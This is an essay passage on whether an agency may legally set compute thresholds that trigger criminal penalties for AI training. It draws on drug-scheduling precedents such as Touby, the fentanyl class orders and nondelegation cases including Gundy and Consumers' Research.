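The closest match to the example offence and its threshold orders is model legislation that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024 for Congress to borrow from. It would create a new agency whose Administrator could use ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking to "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in a list of definitions. The stated purpose is to keep those definitions protective despite changes such as "improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The thresholds it names include those for a high-compute developer, a high-performance chip and a major hardware cluster.

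Whether this power reaches the criminal penalties depends on how the bill's parts fit together. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern:

- A system trained with less than 10^24 operations is initially low-concern, and its developer has no special duties.
- From 10^24 operations a system is at least medium-concern. The developer must register the training plan in advance and test the system every month. If it scores 80% on any of a set of listed benchmarks, training must stop, because the system is now high-concern.
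- A high-concern system needs permits, with separate ones for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the deployment.

Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year in jail. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit, or knowingly violating a permit's conditions, is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

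The criminal penalties therefore depend indirectly on thresholds that the Administrator can change. By September 1 each year, the Administrator must review the thresholds for high-concern systems and correct any that are inadequate. If the Administrator cut the benchmark score from 80% to 70%, a developer whose system scored 75% would need a permit and could commit a crime by continuing without one. Lowering the 10^24 figure to 10^23 would require more developers to register and test monthly, but it would not by itself require any of them to get a permit.

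When the threshold moves, the misdemeanor of training without applying is the more troubling of these crimes, because a developer who never applied may not have realised that the rules had changed. One who trains after a refusal has already heard from the agency and can hardly claim surprise. Zvi had a different complaint, that the penalties discourage developers from applying. Someone who trains without applying risks a misdemeanor, while someone who applies, is turned down and trains anyway risks at least ten years in prison.

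Zvi also thought the yearly review was lopsided. In it, the agency considers whether a threshold is adequate, and Zvi wanted it to consider whether the threshold was still necessary, so that it would relax limits that had stopped making sense. Zvi thought the 10^24 figure was too low, but supported regular adjustment and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defy the rules. Zvi also wanted Congress to give the agency more guidance. The center's *Model Legislation* (2025) page describes a later version that bases permits on independent private audits.

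### Whether training above a threshold is already a crime

No US law in force in December 2026 appears to make it a crime to train an AI model above a compute threshold. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, and so will the RAISE Act when it takes effect. Sanders and Casar's bill proposes prison sentences but has not become law.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this and later pressure on OpenAI amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The administration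 has declined to publish the framework it uses. The think tank's best description of the models covered is that they match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, a standard that changes with every release.

A willful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of certain unreleased or privately held models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The department had chosen the number itself, under a general export statute that does not mention training compute. But the rule restricted where a developer could send a finished model, and did not make it a crime to train a model of any size in the United States.

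## How drug scheduling works and why the Supreme Court upheld it

Since 1970, the US Attorney General has been able to make selling a legal chemical a serious federal crime by adding the chemical to a list. The Controlled Substances Act, which grants this power, is structured much like the example offence with its second sentence. Congress banned making, distributing or possessing a controlled substance and set the prison terms. The lists determine which substances the ban covers, just as a threshold order would determine how many operations are too many.

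The Act calls these five lists schedules. Schedule I, which carries the harshest penalties, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Schedule V, the least strict, includes cough medicines that contain a little codeine. Congress wrote the first entries itself and can still add a drug by passing a law. The Attorney General can also add a drug, remove one or move it between schedules, and has delegated that power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department. The DEA has a slow procedure for permanent listings and a fast one for emergencies.

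### Permanent scheduling

A permanent listing takes five steps:

1. The DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, and for a recommendation on whether to control the drug.
2. The DEA considers eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, the scientific evidence of its effects, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, the risk to public health, the risk that users become dependent, and whether the drug is an immediate precursor of a substance that is already on a schedule.
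3. The DEA makes the findings that the Act prescribes for the schedule it has chosen. For schedule I, these are the three criteria given above.
4. The DEA publishes its proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing. The final rule has to rest on the record of those proceedings.
5. Anyone whom the rule harms can challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

HHS, which has doctors on its staff, can block the prosecutors at the Justice Department from controlling a drug. If HHS recommends against control at the first step of the process, the Attorney General "shall not control the drug", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted the statute in *United States v. Hovey* (1987).

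The second and third steps differ in legal force. The DEA must consider each factor, but it may decide that a factor matters little for a particular drug. The findings, however, are conditions for scheduling. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can add a drug only after finding that it has a potential for abuse and making the findings required for the chosen schedule. If the evidence shows that doctors accept a drug as a treatment, the DEA can't put it in schedule I, however strongly the other considerations favor doing so.

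This process is slow. A Senate committee reported in 1984 that listing a dangerous new drug typically took 6 to 12 months. MDMA (ecstasy) took almost three years, according to the First Circuit's *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987). The DEA wrote its recommendation in January 1984 and sent it to HHS in March. An administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence on an agency's behalf, then heard 33 witnesses and concluded in May 1986 that MDMA met none of the three criteria for schedule I. The judge recommended schedule III, but the head of the DEA disagreed, and the schedule I listing took effect in November 1986.

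The HHS evaluation in that case was less of a check than the statute suggests. The responsible official searched the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and found no reference to MDMA. HHS corrected some typographical errors in the DEA's analysis and agreed with it. An expert veto protects people only if evidence is available and the experts make the effort to look for it.

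### Temporary scheduling

Underground chemists learned to exploit the delay by designing drugs that had nearly the same effects as a listed drug but a slightly different chemical structure, so no schedule covered them. By the time the DEA listed one of these "designer drugs", dealers had been selling it for months and the chemists could move on to the next.

Congress responded in 1984 with temporary scheduling. The Attorney General can place a drug in schedule I after 30 days' notice if he or she finds that doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must consider three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope, duration and significance, and the risk to public health. The statute emphasizes actual abuse, diversion from legitimate channels and secret manufacture or distribution. HHS receives notice and may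 comment, but it cannot veto the listing.

| | Permanent scheduling | Temporary scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Role of HHS | Evaluates the drug and can veto the listing | Receives notice; the DEA considers any comments |
| Factors to consider | Eight | Three |
| Emergency finding | None | Imminent hazard to public safety |
| Findings for the schedule | Required | Required, on the Supreme Court's reading |
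| Available schedules | All five | Schedule I only |
| Public procedure | Notice, comments and a hearing | 30 days' notice |
| Direct appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Duration in 1991 | No limit | One year, plus up to six months |
| Duration today | No limit | Two years, plus up to one year |

In 1991 a temporary order lasted one year, and the Attorney General could extend it by six months once a permanent listing was under way. Congress has since doubled the maximum from 18 months to three years. A temporary order now ends after two years, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the DEA's regulations (last checked in February 2026), and the DEA may extend it by up to one year while it works on a permanent listing, according to a 2023 DEA order.

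The Tenth Circuit pointed out in *United States v. Spain* (1987) that a drug under a temporary order is on the schedule only temporarily, but the penalties are the ordinary ones for schedule I. Someone who sold a drug in the last week of a temporary order could therefore still be in prison years after the drug became legal again.

### Euphoria and the bedroom laboratory

In 1987 the DEA used the new power on 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant known as Euphoria. The drug's effects closely resembled those of amphetamine, but it was not on any schedule. The DEA announced that the drug could cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death, and on October 15 put it into schedule I for a year. In 1988 the agency extended the order by six months.

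Agents arrested Daniel and Lyrissa Touby at their home in Fair Lawn, New Jersey, on January 6, 1989, about three months before the extension was due to run out. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Touby* (1990), the couple's bedroom contained a plexiglass hood with heating elements, a ventilator that carried air out of the house, a respirator, and four pieces of paper with most of the recipe for Euphoria. The ventilator mattered because making the drug produces a toxic gas. Lyrissa had collected some of the ingredients and told an employee of the supplier that they were for sticking decals to T-shirts. A jury convicted both. Daniel received 42 months in prison and Lyrissa 27.

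The Toubys challenged the DEA's power to list Euphoria, not its view that the drug was harmful or its compliance with the rules for listing it. They argued that only Congress can make federal law, and that Congress had never decided that making Euphoria was a crime. A developer could object to a threshold order in the same way.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, rejected the challenge in a divided decision. Judge Hutchinson, dissenting, thought the statute let the Attorney General define criminal conduct. The majority called that overstated. In its view, Congress had defined the crime and described in general terms what belonged in schedule I, and the Attorney General was merely designating the drugs that fit the description. The majority added that the Attorney General had been listing drugs permanently since 1970 and that courts had consistently upheld that power.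 Congress could not point to such a history for a crime based on training compute.

Other appeals courts disagreed about whether the fast procedure was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit had upheld it in 1988. The Tenth Circuit struck it down in 1990 and threw out charges against three people accused of making and distributing another designer drug, according to that court's 1991 opinion in *United States v. Widdowson*. The court wrote in 1990 that the Attorney General had "unfettered discretion" to put a drug into schedule I temporarily. So in 1990 the same kind of DEA order could support a prison sentence in New Jersey but not in New Mexico.

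### The argument that crimes need more guidance

The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in May 1991 with a unanimous decision in *Touby v. United States*. Justice O'Connor wrote the opinion.

The Toubys' lawyer, Joel Klein, conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, and the Court thought this wise. It had already accepted laws directing officials to recover "excessive profits" from military contractors, to fix "fair and equitable" prices and to license broadcasters in the "public interest", so it would have been difficult to call the drug statute too vague.

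The Toubys argued instead that an intelligible principle is not enough when people can go to prison for breaking an agency's rule. They said Congress should have to give the agency more specific guidance in such cases, because criminal rules threaten personal liberty more than ordinary regulation does.

The Court did not decide whether criminal delegations need more guidance than others. It said that its earlier cases were "not entirely clear" on the point, but that the drug statute would be valid even if more guidance were required. *Touby* is therefore good authority for a compute statute that constrains the agency about as tightly as the drug statute constrains the Attorney General, but much weaker authority for a looser one. If a legislature merely told an agency to update the threshold in the public interest, *Touby* would not establish that this was enough guidance for a crime. Judges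 have since disagreed about the question the Court left open.

### The restrictions the Court relied on

Before it could put Euphoria into schedule I, even temporarily, the government had to satisfy all of these conditions:

- **An emergency.** The Attorney General had to find that listing the drug was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
- **Relevant evidence.** The Attorney General had to consider the three factors about abuse and public health, including actual abuse, diversion and secret manufacture or distribution.
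- **Public notice.** The Attorney General had to publish notice of the proposed listing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, 30 days in advance.
- **Outside expertise.** The Attorney General had to notify HHS and take any comments from it into consideration.
- **Findings about the drug.** The Attorney General had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

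The Court called these "multiple specific restrictions" on the Attorney General's discretion to define criminal conduct and held that they satisfied the nondelegation doctrine. It did not rank them or say how many Congress could have left out. A compute statute that omitted one of them might therefore still be valid, but its validity would be less certain.

The findings about the drug may have made the biggest difference, because some lower courts had thought the fast procedure didn't require them. In *Spain*, the Tenth Circuit had described temporary scheduling as needing only a general conclusion about public safety, after which the drug went into schedule I whether or not it belonged there. The Ninth Circuit likewise said in *United States v. Emerson* (1988) that the fast procedure "requires no findings at all", although the judges still thought the delegation valid. In *Touby*, the Supreme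 Court upheld the Act on a considerably stricter reading than the one the Tenth Circuit had struck down. Congress had excused the Attorney General from getting HHS's approval, but a separate section said that no drug could go into a schedule without the findings for that schedule, and the government accepted in its brief that this applied to temporary orders too.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not count the 18-month time limit among the restrictions on the Attorney General's choice, though it mentioned the limit when describing the procedure and again when discussing court review. The Third and Ninth Circuits had given the limit more weight, treating an order's short duration as a reason to accept fewer procedures. A threshold order that never expires would fit the Supreme Court's list well enough, but it would lose some support from the lower courts. On their reasoning, Congress also slightly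 weakened the case for fewer procedures when it doubled the limit to three years.

### One officer who both lists and prosecutes

Klein spent much of the oral argument on a different objection, that the Attorney General should not be able to create a crime and then prosecute people for it. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript shows that this argument went badly. Klein argued that the Constitution requires separate judgments about what should be a crime and whom to charge. Klein accepted permanent scheduling because HHS could veto a listing, but objected that temporary scheduling left both judgments to one department.

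Justice Scalia replied that even if HHS defined a crime and the Justice Department prosecuted it, the same President would be in charge of both departments. The two functions were also already separate, since the DEA had listed Euphoria and a US Attorney had brought the charges. When Klein was asked for a case supporting a separation of powers within the executive branch, the best available were decisions about parole hearings, which rested on due process.

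The Court agreed with Scalia. The separation of powers concerns how the Constitution divides authority among Congress, the President and the courts, and Congress may divide work within the executive branch as it likes. Whether the Attorney General was the right official was a policy question. Congress could therefore let the Justice Department both set a compute threshold and prosecute developers who exceeded it, and this would not violate the separation of powers. Justice Marshall noted in a concurrence, however, that due process might limit some combinations of functions.

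There are practical reasons to have a technical agency revise the threshold instead of the Justice Department. The agency would know more about training methods and have less to gain from a threshold that made convictions easier. Klein also reported that the Justice Department had opposed giving the Environmental Protection Agency criminal enforcement powers. The government's lawyer, Jeffrey Minear, answered that such positions were about policy and had no bearing on what the Constitution required.

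### Court review and the handover to the DEA

The Toubys also objected to a clause saying that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". They argued that an intelligible principle is meant to let a court check whether the agency has followed it, and that this clause prevented the check. The Court held that the clause only postponed direct challenges, for up to 18 months, until the permanent scheduling process was over. A defendant could still challenge the order during that time as a defence to prosecution.

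Finally, they argued that Congress had given the power to the Attorney General and had never authorized the Attorney General to delegate it to the DEA. The Court pointed to a section of the Act that lets the Attorney General delegate "any of his functions" to any officer or employee of the Justice Department. It found no exception in the temporary scheduling provisions, so it held that the delegation was lawful.

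One exchange at oral argument, which the opinion doesn't mention, could matter for AI. Justice Stevens asked whether making Euphoria was already illegal before the DEA listed it. Minear said it was, because drug manufacturers have to register with the FDA, and an unregistered one could get up to a year in jail. On that view, a temporary order mainly raised the penalty. Klein disagreed, saying that until the DEA acted, a registered manufacturer could lawfully have made Euphoria at home and anyone could have possessed it. A threshold order would change more than the penalty, because the runs it newly covered would have been entirely lawful the day before.

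### MDMA and the orders that failed

*Touby* makes it hard to challenge the scheduling power as a whole, but drug defendants have had more success challenging particular scheduling orders. Most of the successful challenges involved MDMA.

On May 31, 1985, the DEA published a notice that included an order placing MDMA in schedule I from July 1. The agency relied on a 1973 regulation in which the Attorney General had delegated to it the powers created by the 1970 Act. Congress had not yet created temporary scheduling when that regulation was issued.

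William Spain pleaded guilty to possessing MDMA with intent to distribute it, while keeping the right to appeal, and received two years in prison. The Tenth Circuit reversed his conviction in July 1987. The judges thought the fast procedure was too different from the slow one to assume that the old regulation covered it. They wrote that because the executive branch was creating a crime, every part of the process had to conform strictly to the law. The Ninth Circuit followed in 1988, reversing the convictions of three men who had pleaded guilty to MDMA charges. It upheld the statute itself but said that a power that left the Attorney General with so much discretion had to be delegated explicitly. The judges were also reluctant to criminalize conduct on the West Coast that was not a crime in the states under the Tenth Circuit.

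The Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. Caudle* (1987) reached a similar result over timing. The statute bars the Attorney General from issuing a temporary order until 30 days after publishing a notice of intent. The DEA had put both in one document, with the order taking effect a month later. The public had a month's warning, but the court upheld the dismissal of the charges because the agency had issued the order too early. The DEA could have avoided the problem by issuing the order in a second short document in July.

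In July 1987, nearly three years after Congress created temporary scheduling, the Attorney General corrected the delegation to the DEA with a new regulation that covered later amendments to the Act. The DEA listed Euphoria that October. If it had done so six months earlier, the Toubys might well have gone free on the same ground as Spain.

A threshold order could fail in the same way. Congress would probably give the power to a Cabinet secretary, who would delegate it to an office with technical staff. If the paperwork for that delegation were missing, or the office published its order a day early, a developer could escape conviction without making a constitutional argument. These mistakes are easy to avoid, but the DEA made two of them when it first tried to schedule a well-known drug.

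Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA as a treatment, challenged the drug's permanent listing in court. He disputed the DEA's finding that MDMA had no accepted medical use. The DEA had reasoned that a drug could not have an accepted use or accepted safety unless the FDA had approved it for sale across state lines. The First Circuit held that Congress had not intended this rule. The FDA can refuse approval for reasons unrelated to medical value, such as missing patent information or a misleading label. Nobody had a commercial reason to seek approval for MDMA, because no company could patent it. The court vacated the listing and told the DEA to reconsider without treating the lack of approval as conclusive.

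Grinspoon's other objections failed. The DEA had made 46 findings about MDMA's similarity to drugs with a high potential for abuse, based on its chemistry and on animal experiments, and the court accepted that method. A judge reviewing such evidence asks only whether a reasonable person could find it adequate. This standard left the DEA some room for scientific error, but did not allow it to replace the test Congress had written with one that was easier to apply.

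Suppose Congress required an agency setting a new compute threshold to find that models above it present a catastrophic risk. The agency might be similarly tempted to assume that any model trained with enough operations meets the test, because compute is easier to measure than risk. A court following the reasoning in *Grinspoon* could throw out the order unless the agency had examined what models of that size can do.

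The DEA eventually succeeded in placing MDMA in schedule I. The Fifth Circuit had accepted that placement as proper by 1990, as it noted in *United States v. Williamson* (1993), but this did not rescue the prosecutions the government had already lost.

### The Analogue Act

Even when temporary scheduling works perfectly, the DEA can list a drug only after someone has made it, sold it and attracted police attention, and the agency must then give a month's notice. Minear told the Supreme Court that agents often raided a laboratory, tested what they found and discovered that the drug was unlisted. The people who ran that laboratory can't be convicted under a listing made after the raid.

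In 1986, two years after it created temporary scheduling, Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The act covers substances whose chemical structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a drug in schedule I or II. If the maker intends such an analogue for human consumption, the law treats it like a controlled substance. The DEA doesn't have to list it or hold a hearing first, so a chemist can't avoid the law by altering one part of a molecule.

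The drawback of the analogue rules is that whether they cover a drug has to be argued in court. A laboratory test shows whether a powder is a listed drug, but for an analogue the prosecutor also has to show that it is similar enough to one. Even the basic test for similarity is described differently: the First Circuit described it as similarity in structure and effect, while the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes it as similarity in one or the other. The DEA has said that relying on the analogue rules may control a drug less effectively than listing it.

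The performance test in the May 2024 text of California's SB 1047 would have moved the argument to court in much the same way.

### Fentanyl and scheduling by class

Fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, was hard to control by listing drugs one at a time because chemists can alter the molecule in thousands of ways. Fentanyl itself is in schedule II because hospitals use it for pain. At the end of December 2017, the DEA (2017) gave notice that it would temporarily schedule the whole family of variants at once. The order took effect on February 6, 2018, and defined "fentanyl-related substances" by their chemical structure, whereas earlier orders had generally named individual drugs.

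The class order was supposed to last two years while the DEA prepared a permanent listing, but the agency never produced one. The Congressional Research Service explains that nobody knew the effects, medical uses or potential for abuse of many of these chemicals. Some might do nothing at all. This uncertainty seems to have prevented the DEA from scheduling the full class permanently. DEA and HHS officials asked Congress to act, and Congress extended the temporary order on the day it was due to expire, then several more times.

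Requiring findings creates a problem that the *Touby* opinion doesn't discuss. The requirement makes a delegation easier to defend because the agency can't act without evidence, but it can also stop the agency from acting when a danger is plausible but unstudied. On the Supreme Court's reading, even the temporary order needed the three schedule I findings, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with how little anyone knew about most of the class. A compute agency could face the same problem if it had good reason to expect that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would soon be dangerous but had no such model to test.

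Congress eventually wrote the class into the statute. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, which became law on July 16, 2025, covers substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another single ring. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that meet this definition, but the list is only a guide, and an unlisted substance that meets the definition is still illegal. Congress also applied mandatory minimum sentences to some offences involving the class. The nondelegation objection largely disappears because Congress itself decided what the crime covers.

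Congress took almost seven and a half years from the first class order to do this. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the definition includes inactive substances and leaves out dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or have been modified in other ways. An earlier bill would have defined the class by how the drugs act on the body's opioid receptors, which tracks the danger more closely but is harder to determine from a chemical formula. Lawmakers regulating AI face a similar choice between defining what the law covers by compute and defining it by capability.

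One advantage of a compute threshold over a list of drugs is that it covers every run above the number, including designs nobody has thought of yet. In that respect it resembles the fentanyl class. But a chemist usually has to change a molecule on purpose to get around the drug schedules, whereas a compute threshold becomes less effective over time even if every developer tries to obey the law.

Removing a substance from the list can also be slow. Several fentanyl bills would have created a quick way to release a substance that turned out to pose little or no risk of abuse, but the 2025 Act did not include one. The DEA has to use its ordinary procedure for each substance, or Congress has to pass another law.

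## What guidance Congress must give an agency

The Toubys' lawyer conceded that the drug statute contained an intelligible principle, so the Supreme Court did not have to explain how much guidance is enough. The intelligible principle test comes from a 1928 tariff case. In 2019 three dissenting Justices tried to replace it with a stricter test. They have not succeeded so far, but their dissent is the best indication of what such a test would require.

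### A tariff, hot oil and chickens

In the 1920s Congress put a tariff of four cents a pound on imports of barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, and let the President adjust that rate by up to 50%. He could do so only to equalize production costs between American firms and their foreign competitors. The rate could therefore range from two to six cents, depending on what he found about those costs. Justice Gorsuch described these limits in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

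In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a unanimous Court disagreed with a company that had to pay the tariff and argued that Congress had less freedom to delegate when using its power to tax. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate such a task if it will "lay down by legislative act an intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

To apply the test today, a court asks what general policy the agency must pursue, where its authority ends, and whether judges and the public could tell if the agency had disobeyed. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs very little guidance to define a "country elevator" for storing grain, but much more to write rules that will affect the entire national economy.

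The two laws that the Court struck down in 1935 gave the President almost no guidance. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned "hot oil", petroleum that producers had pumped or taken out of storage beyond state quotas. Congress let the President ban shipping it across state lines but didn't say when or why he should.

The statute in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* was worse because it let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond a general aim of reviving and expanding the economy. A group of New York poultry butchers wrote their trade's code. One rule made it a federal crime for a butcher to let a customer choose an individual chicken, and kosher butchers like the Schechters found the rules hard to follow. The Schechters were convicted of selling one "unfit" chicken, among other counts. The Supreme Court then struck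 down the law, which Justice Cardozo called "delegation running riot".

Clarke (2026), paraphrasing the law professor Cass Sunstein, writes that the nondelegation doctrine has had one good year, 1935, and more than two hundred bad ones. Since then the Court has upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and another to stop companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably" among their investors. Neither phrase contains a number or settles many cases by itself. The Court looks at the rest of the statute to decide what such a phrase requires.

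### The people convicted before the Act

The stricter test comes from a case about sex offender registration. Congress passed the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act in 2006, after gaps in state laws let more than 100,000 offenders escape registration. The Act requires offenders to register in every state where they live, work or study, for 15 years, 25 years or life. Someone who has to register, travels between states and knowingly fails to register can go to prison for up to ten years.

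Congress wrote more than 20 pages of requirements for people convicted after the Act. For the roughly 500,000 people convicted before it, Congress mostly left the decision to the Attorney General, who "shall have the authority to specify the applicability" of the requirements to them. In February 2007 the Attorney General issued a rule applying the requirements in full to all of them.

Herman Gundy pleaded guilty in Maryland in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor. After prison he moved to New York, where he never registered as a sex offender, and a federal court convicted him of failing to register. The Supreme Court had already held in 2012 that the Act did not cover offenders convicted before it passed, like Gundy, until the Attorney General applied it to them. His crime therefore depended on an official's order, as a developer's crime would if an agency lowered the compute threshold.

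In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Gundy argued that the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act let the Attorney General require all, some or none of the offenders convicted before the Act to register, and change that policy at any time. Justice Kagan, writing for four of the eight Supreme Court Justices who took part, agreed that such a statute would raise a nondelegation question. But she read the Act to require the Attorney General to register all of these offenders as soon as feasible, with discretion only over the practical difficulties of doing so.

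They based this reading on the Act's text and on what members of Congress had said about it. The Act announced a "comprehensive" national system, and a system that left out most existing offenders would hardly be comprehensive. It defined a sex offender as someone who "was convicted" of a sex offence, in the past tense. Members of Congress had repeatedly spoken of finding the missing offenders. The section's title referred to people "unable to comply" with the normal deadline, which was to register before release from prison. Many people convicted before the Act could not meet that deadline because they had already been released. Gundy's own lawyer conceded that a law with this meaning would probably be constitutional, so the reading largely decided the case.

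Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, called the feasibility requirement a "figment of the government's (very recent) imagination". The provision doesn't contain the word "feasible", and in the 2012 case the Justice Department had told the Court that the Act did not require the Attorney General to act at all. Even if Congress had written "feasible", the word could refer to technology, cost, administration or politics, and a court would struggle to say when an Attorney General had broken the rule.

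Gorsuch also pointed out that Attorneys General had changed their minds about which past offenders to register. Kagan replied that those changes were in guidelines telling states how to qualify for federal money, and that the rule for the offenders themselves had stayed the same since 2007. Kagan seems right, but how officials have used a power doesn't settle how much power Congress gave them. Gorsuch has the better argument on the provision's wording. The case shows how far some judges will go to find a limit in other parts of a statute, such as its statement of purpose. If a legislature writes the limit into the delegation itself, it doesn't have to rely on judges being willing to do this.

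Gundy lost by five votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh, who had joined the Court after the argument, took no part. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but did not join Kagan's opinion. He wrote that he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing, but that without a majority it would be "freakish" to single out this law.

Sohoni points out in *Opinion analysis* that Alito's vote deprived Kagan of a majority and also prevented a 4–4 tie. A tie would have left Gundy's conviction in place without setting a precedent. The law survived, but four Justices were now open to a new test, and the newest member of the Court had not said what he thought.

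### Justice Gorsuch's alternative

Gorsuch objects that lawyers turned a passing remark into the existing test. On his account, Taft used "intelligible principle" to sum up older limits on delegation, and until the late 1940s nobody relied on the phrase to rescue a statute that failed those limits. The Constitution makes laws hard to pass so that people face fewer and more stable rules and know which politicians to blame for them. When Congress delegates a hard choice, its members can take credit for dealing with the problem and blame the executive for the result.

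Under the older approach, as Gorsuch describes it, Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct, but the executive can help in three ways.

Congress can let officials "fill up the details" of a law. In 1897 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the tax authorities design stamps for packages of margarine, and in 1911 it upheld one that let the Secretary of Agriculture regulate the use of public forests to protect them from destruction. The forest rules mattered far more than the stamps, so the details left to officials can be important. But Congress must set standards precise enough for courts and the public to check whether officials have followed them.

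Congress can also write a rule whose application depends on a fact the executive must find. When Britain and France were both interfering with American trade during the Napoleonic Wars, Congress provided that if the President found that one of them had stopped, an embargo would apply to the other. Congress later made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful only if the Secretary of War found that the bridge would not obstruct ships on the East River. In both cases Congress had decided what would follow from the finding, and the official only had to determine whether the condition was met.

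Finally, Congress can assign tasks that are not legislative. The President has his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces, so Congress can give him broad discretion in those areas. Gorsuch thought this might explain why the Court had let the President specify the aggravating factors that allow a court-martial to impose the death penalty for murder.

The registration law fit none of these descriptions. Deciding whether half a million people had to register was more than a detail, Congress had not named any fact for the Attorney General to find, and registration had nothing to do with the President's own powers. Gorsuch was particularly troubled that the country's chief prosecutor had in effect written a criminal code.

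*Touby* fares better in the dissent. Gorsuch wrote that the Court had approved temporary scheduling because it seemed to see the Attorney General's job as essentially one of finding facts. The decision "may have at least begun" to ask the right questions, which for Gorsuch are these:

- Does the statute give the executive only the job of finding facts?
- Does it say which facts the executive must consider and what criteria to measure them against?
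- Did Congress make the policy judgments itself?

He did not say that the drug statute passes, and his phrase "whether or not one agrees with its characterization of the statute" leaves room to doubt that the Attorney General only finds facts. But his example of a valid registration law borrows from the drug statute. He said Congress could have required everyone convicted before the Act to register, then let the Attorney General exempt people who did not pose an "imminent hazard to the public safety". In that version, Congress decides that the law covers everyone, and the Attorney General can only grant exemptions.

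This test's weakness is that officials often can't separate fact from policy. A chemist can establish that a drug causes seizures, but whether they amount to an imminent hazard depends partly on how much danger the public should tolerate, which Congress hasn't specified. Gorsuch admitted that details can be hard to tell from policy, and cited James Madison on the difficulty of defining legislative power at all. Kagan warned that if the registration law was invalid, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". She was probably exaggerating, since Gorsuch would let agencies do a great deal of fact-finding and fill in many details. He also noted that Congress can ask experts to recommend legislation, as California and New York do for their compute thresholds. But a judge applying his test would have to decide, statute by statute, which choices are too important to delegate, and the three questions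 provide no rule for deciding.

For a few years, Gorsuch's dissent looked likely to become law. Kavanaugh wrote in November 2019 that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration in future cases". Open Casebook reproduces that statement beside a law professor's prediction that the dissent might prevail. In July 2024, a year before the next major case, Thomas counted at least five Justices who had expressed interest in reconsidering the Court's approach, according to Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025).

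### The refusal to require a number

American phone bills often include a charge for "universal service". Under a 1996 law, telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue from interstate and international service. The rate rose from below 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% by 2025, partly because that revenue shrank. Congress told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programs, but never set a rate or a cap.

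Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress could not let an agency raise taxes without a numerical limit. The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in its favor, but the Supreme Court reversed in June 2025 by six votes to three, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority.

Kagan, writing for the Court this time, kept the intelligible-principle test and refused to add a numerical requirement. *Hampton* and a 1989 case about pipeline fees had already rejected a special rule for taxes. A numerical requirement would also endanger laws that fund bank regulators without naming a figure, and it might not restrain an agency. If Congress let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, the agency could still do nearly anything it wanted despite the cap.

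The majority thought the wording of the 1996 law restrained the FCC more than such a cap would. The word "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if they order 500 boxes of pizza. The FCC also can't inflate the programs to justify collecting more, because the Court read the law to allow subsidies only for services that are essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

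Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC would redefine from time to time as technology advanced. The challengers said this let the agency define the program however it liked. The Court saw no problem, because a program tied to landlines would have become obsolete, and the agency still had to apply the same criteria to each new service. This reasoning helps any statute that has to keep up with a fast-moving technology, because it lets the agency change what the law covers as long as Congress sets the criteria for the change and those criteria stay the same.

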